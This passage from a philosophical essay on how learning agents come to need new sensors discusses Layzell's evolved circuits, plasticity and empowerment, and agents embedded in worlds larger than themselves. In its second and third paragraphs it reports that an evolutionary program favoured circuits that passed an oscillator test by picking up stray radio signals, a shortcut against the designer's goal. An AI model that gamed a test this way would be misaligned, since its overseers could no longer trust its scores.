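where *a* is the strength of the output and *k* is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples taken over two milliseconds, so it rewards a steady output. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was only noise, because evolution hadn't got started without this.

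Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which stayed steady long enough to pass the test. They used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Their output voltage often rose when somebody brought a hand close to them.

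*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a later article by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, originally said "we achieved this" about the aerial, and the journal printed a correction crediting the circuits. The correction matters because nobody in the laboratory had wanted a radio. Layzell wanted an oscillator, and by his standards the radio was a shortcut. The program selected the radio for its score, but the goal behind the scoring was Layzell's, and the circuits had no aims of their own. The program received only the circuits' scores, yet it found a way to use a source of radio waves that its programmer hadn't considered.

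Bird and Layzell argue that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is practically impossible, because a programmer must specify in advance how each part of the simulated world can affect the sensors. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, similarly attributes the problem to the sharp separation between organism and environment in most simulations. In principle, someone could simulate the physics of the board and the radio waves without thinking of an aerial. But this is difficult in practice. When Bird and Layzell simulated one of the successful oscillators, including the stray electrical effects they expected, it didn't oscillate.

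### A telescope for an unseen planet

Suppose an astronomer sees a planet drifting from the path that theory predicts. Another planet, too faint to see, would explain the drift, and the astronomer can use the theory to work out roughly where to look. The astronomer expects the new planet to be 100 times fainter than the faintest object visible through a telescope with a 10-centimetre mirror. A mirror ten times as wide collects 100 times as much light, so the astronomer builds a telescope with a one-metre mirror.

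An astronomer with a question can work out on paper which mirror to build before the telescope exists. Pask's threads, by contrast, had to grow before extra current could favour some of them, and Layzell's circuits had to pick up radio signals before they could earn a score for it. The question is also the astronomer's own, even if somebody else pays for the telescope, and finding nothing can answer it. In the 19th century, similar reasoning on paper led astronomers to discover Neptune, but also to propose a planet inside Mercury's orbit that turned out not to exist.

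### Where the demand was before the sensor

A defender of step 5 can reply that the planet's light matters to the astronomer only once the telescope delivers it. By then the boundary has moved out to the telescope's mirror, and everything the astronomer learns still arrives at a boundary. Pask's remarks support this reply. He said a sense organ specifies the boundary between a machine and its environment, so a machine that builds its own sense organs has a boundary that keeps changing.

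The defender is right about evidence, but that doesn't explain the robot's demand for a purity sensor before the new boundary existed. When the robot calculated that the sensor was worth 2.68, none of its inputs carried any information about purity. If the robot could need to learn only about its existing inputs, it should have calculated a value of zero.

The new sensor's value to the robot depends on how well its readings track the water. A sensor that always reads "clean" would also give the robot future inputs, but it would be worthless, so the defender can't explain what the robot needed just by saying that it needed future inputs. The defender could instead widen the claim to cover anything a learner could ever build a sensor for. That would rescue step 5 by removing most of its content, because a learner could then need to learn about anything detectable.

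Building sensors also changes what step 3 covers. The sound tank and the dry one with the deceptive circuit are observationally equivalent for a robot that can only work the valve, but not for one that can also make a dipstick and attach it to a new wire.

This answer to the defender works for a robot with a goal about the water, but not for an agent that wants only reward. It also doesn't apply to Pask's dish, where the earlier demand was in the minds of Pask and Beer. The immune system is a better case for the critic. A new virus can kill an animal before the animal has any antibody that binds to it. The animal therefore needs to detect the virus before it has a sensor for it, and no experimenter has set it that task.

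### How far inputs can move an agent

A new sensor makes no difference to what an agent does unless the agent's actions depend on it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines an agent's *plasticity* as the amount of information that flows from its observations to its actions. If each observation *O*ᵢ comes just before the action *A*ᵢ, this amount over *n* steps is

$$I(O_{1:n} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

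Each term measures how much the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. For a range of possible environments, the definition takes the largest total among them.

Suppose a gauge reads "full" or "low" at random, with equal probability, and a robot opens its valve whenever the reading is "low". The robot's plasticity is one bit per step. If it ignored the gauge, its plasticity would be zero. Adding an equally unpredictable purity sensor can't raise its plasticity above one bit per step if the robot can still only open or shut the valve. If it can also choose whether to boil the water, the limit rises to two bits.

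*Empowerment* measures influence in the other direction, from an agent's actions to its later observations. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, since both describe the same flow of information. The paper also proves that an agent can't maximize its own plasticity and empowerment over the same period. In its example, a mouse lives in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse receives the most new information. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse receives none. A robot that holds its float in place with a magnet likewise receives no new information from the float, because it controls the float's position.

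Plasticity measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions, whether or not that influence is useful. A robot that opens its valve in response to meaningless flickers on the gauge may have high plasticity. An agent in a completely deterministic environment has none, even if it gradually learns a complicated timetable, because only one sequence of observations is possible given its actions. The paper suggests that measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs, rather than its actions, could avoid this result for agents with limited memory.

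The definition also requires a fixed set of possible observations. We can use it to compare a robot that has a purity sensor with one that doesn't, but not to express the second robot's reason for getting a sensor.

### Agents smaller than their worlds

Even an agent with excellent sensors may be unable to store everything it could use. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat an agent as part of the world it learns about. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent inside the grid would occupy a finite number of cells, so the world would always be larger than the agent, and there would be some behaviour the agent couldn't produce.

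Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent a goal called *interactivity*. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In practice, they compare two predictors of the agent's own observations and actions, one frozen at the present moment and one that keeps learning. The score is the amount by which the frozen predictor's squared errors exceed the other's. They prove that if an agent with this goal stops learning, it does worse than it could.

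That result follows almost directly from the goal. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are the same and the score is zero. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as keeping a tank full, must learn forever.

Their experiment may even help a defender of step 5. The agent in it observes only its own actions, so it receives no information from outside. A network with only linear layers still kept finding new patterns to produce and learn, and its actions resembled a slowly changing wave. A comparable nonlinear network failed to keep this up. The linear network's success suggests that a need to keep learning is not always a need to learn about the outside world.

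A small robot in a large house has reason to keep learning simply because its memory is limited. If it can remember only one pattern of water use, it will have to replace that pattern when guests arrive and again when they leave. It also has to choose what to remember, such as when people take baths, which affects when it should open the valve, rather than the colour of the bathroom tiles.
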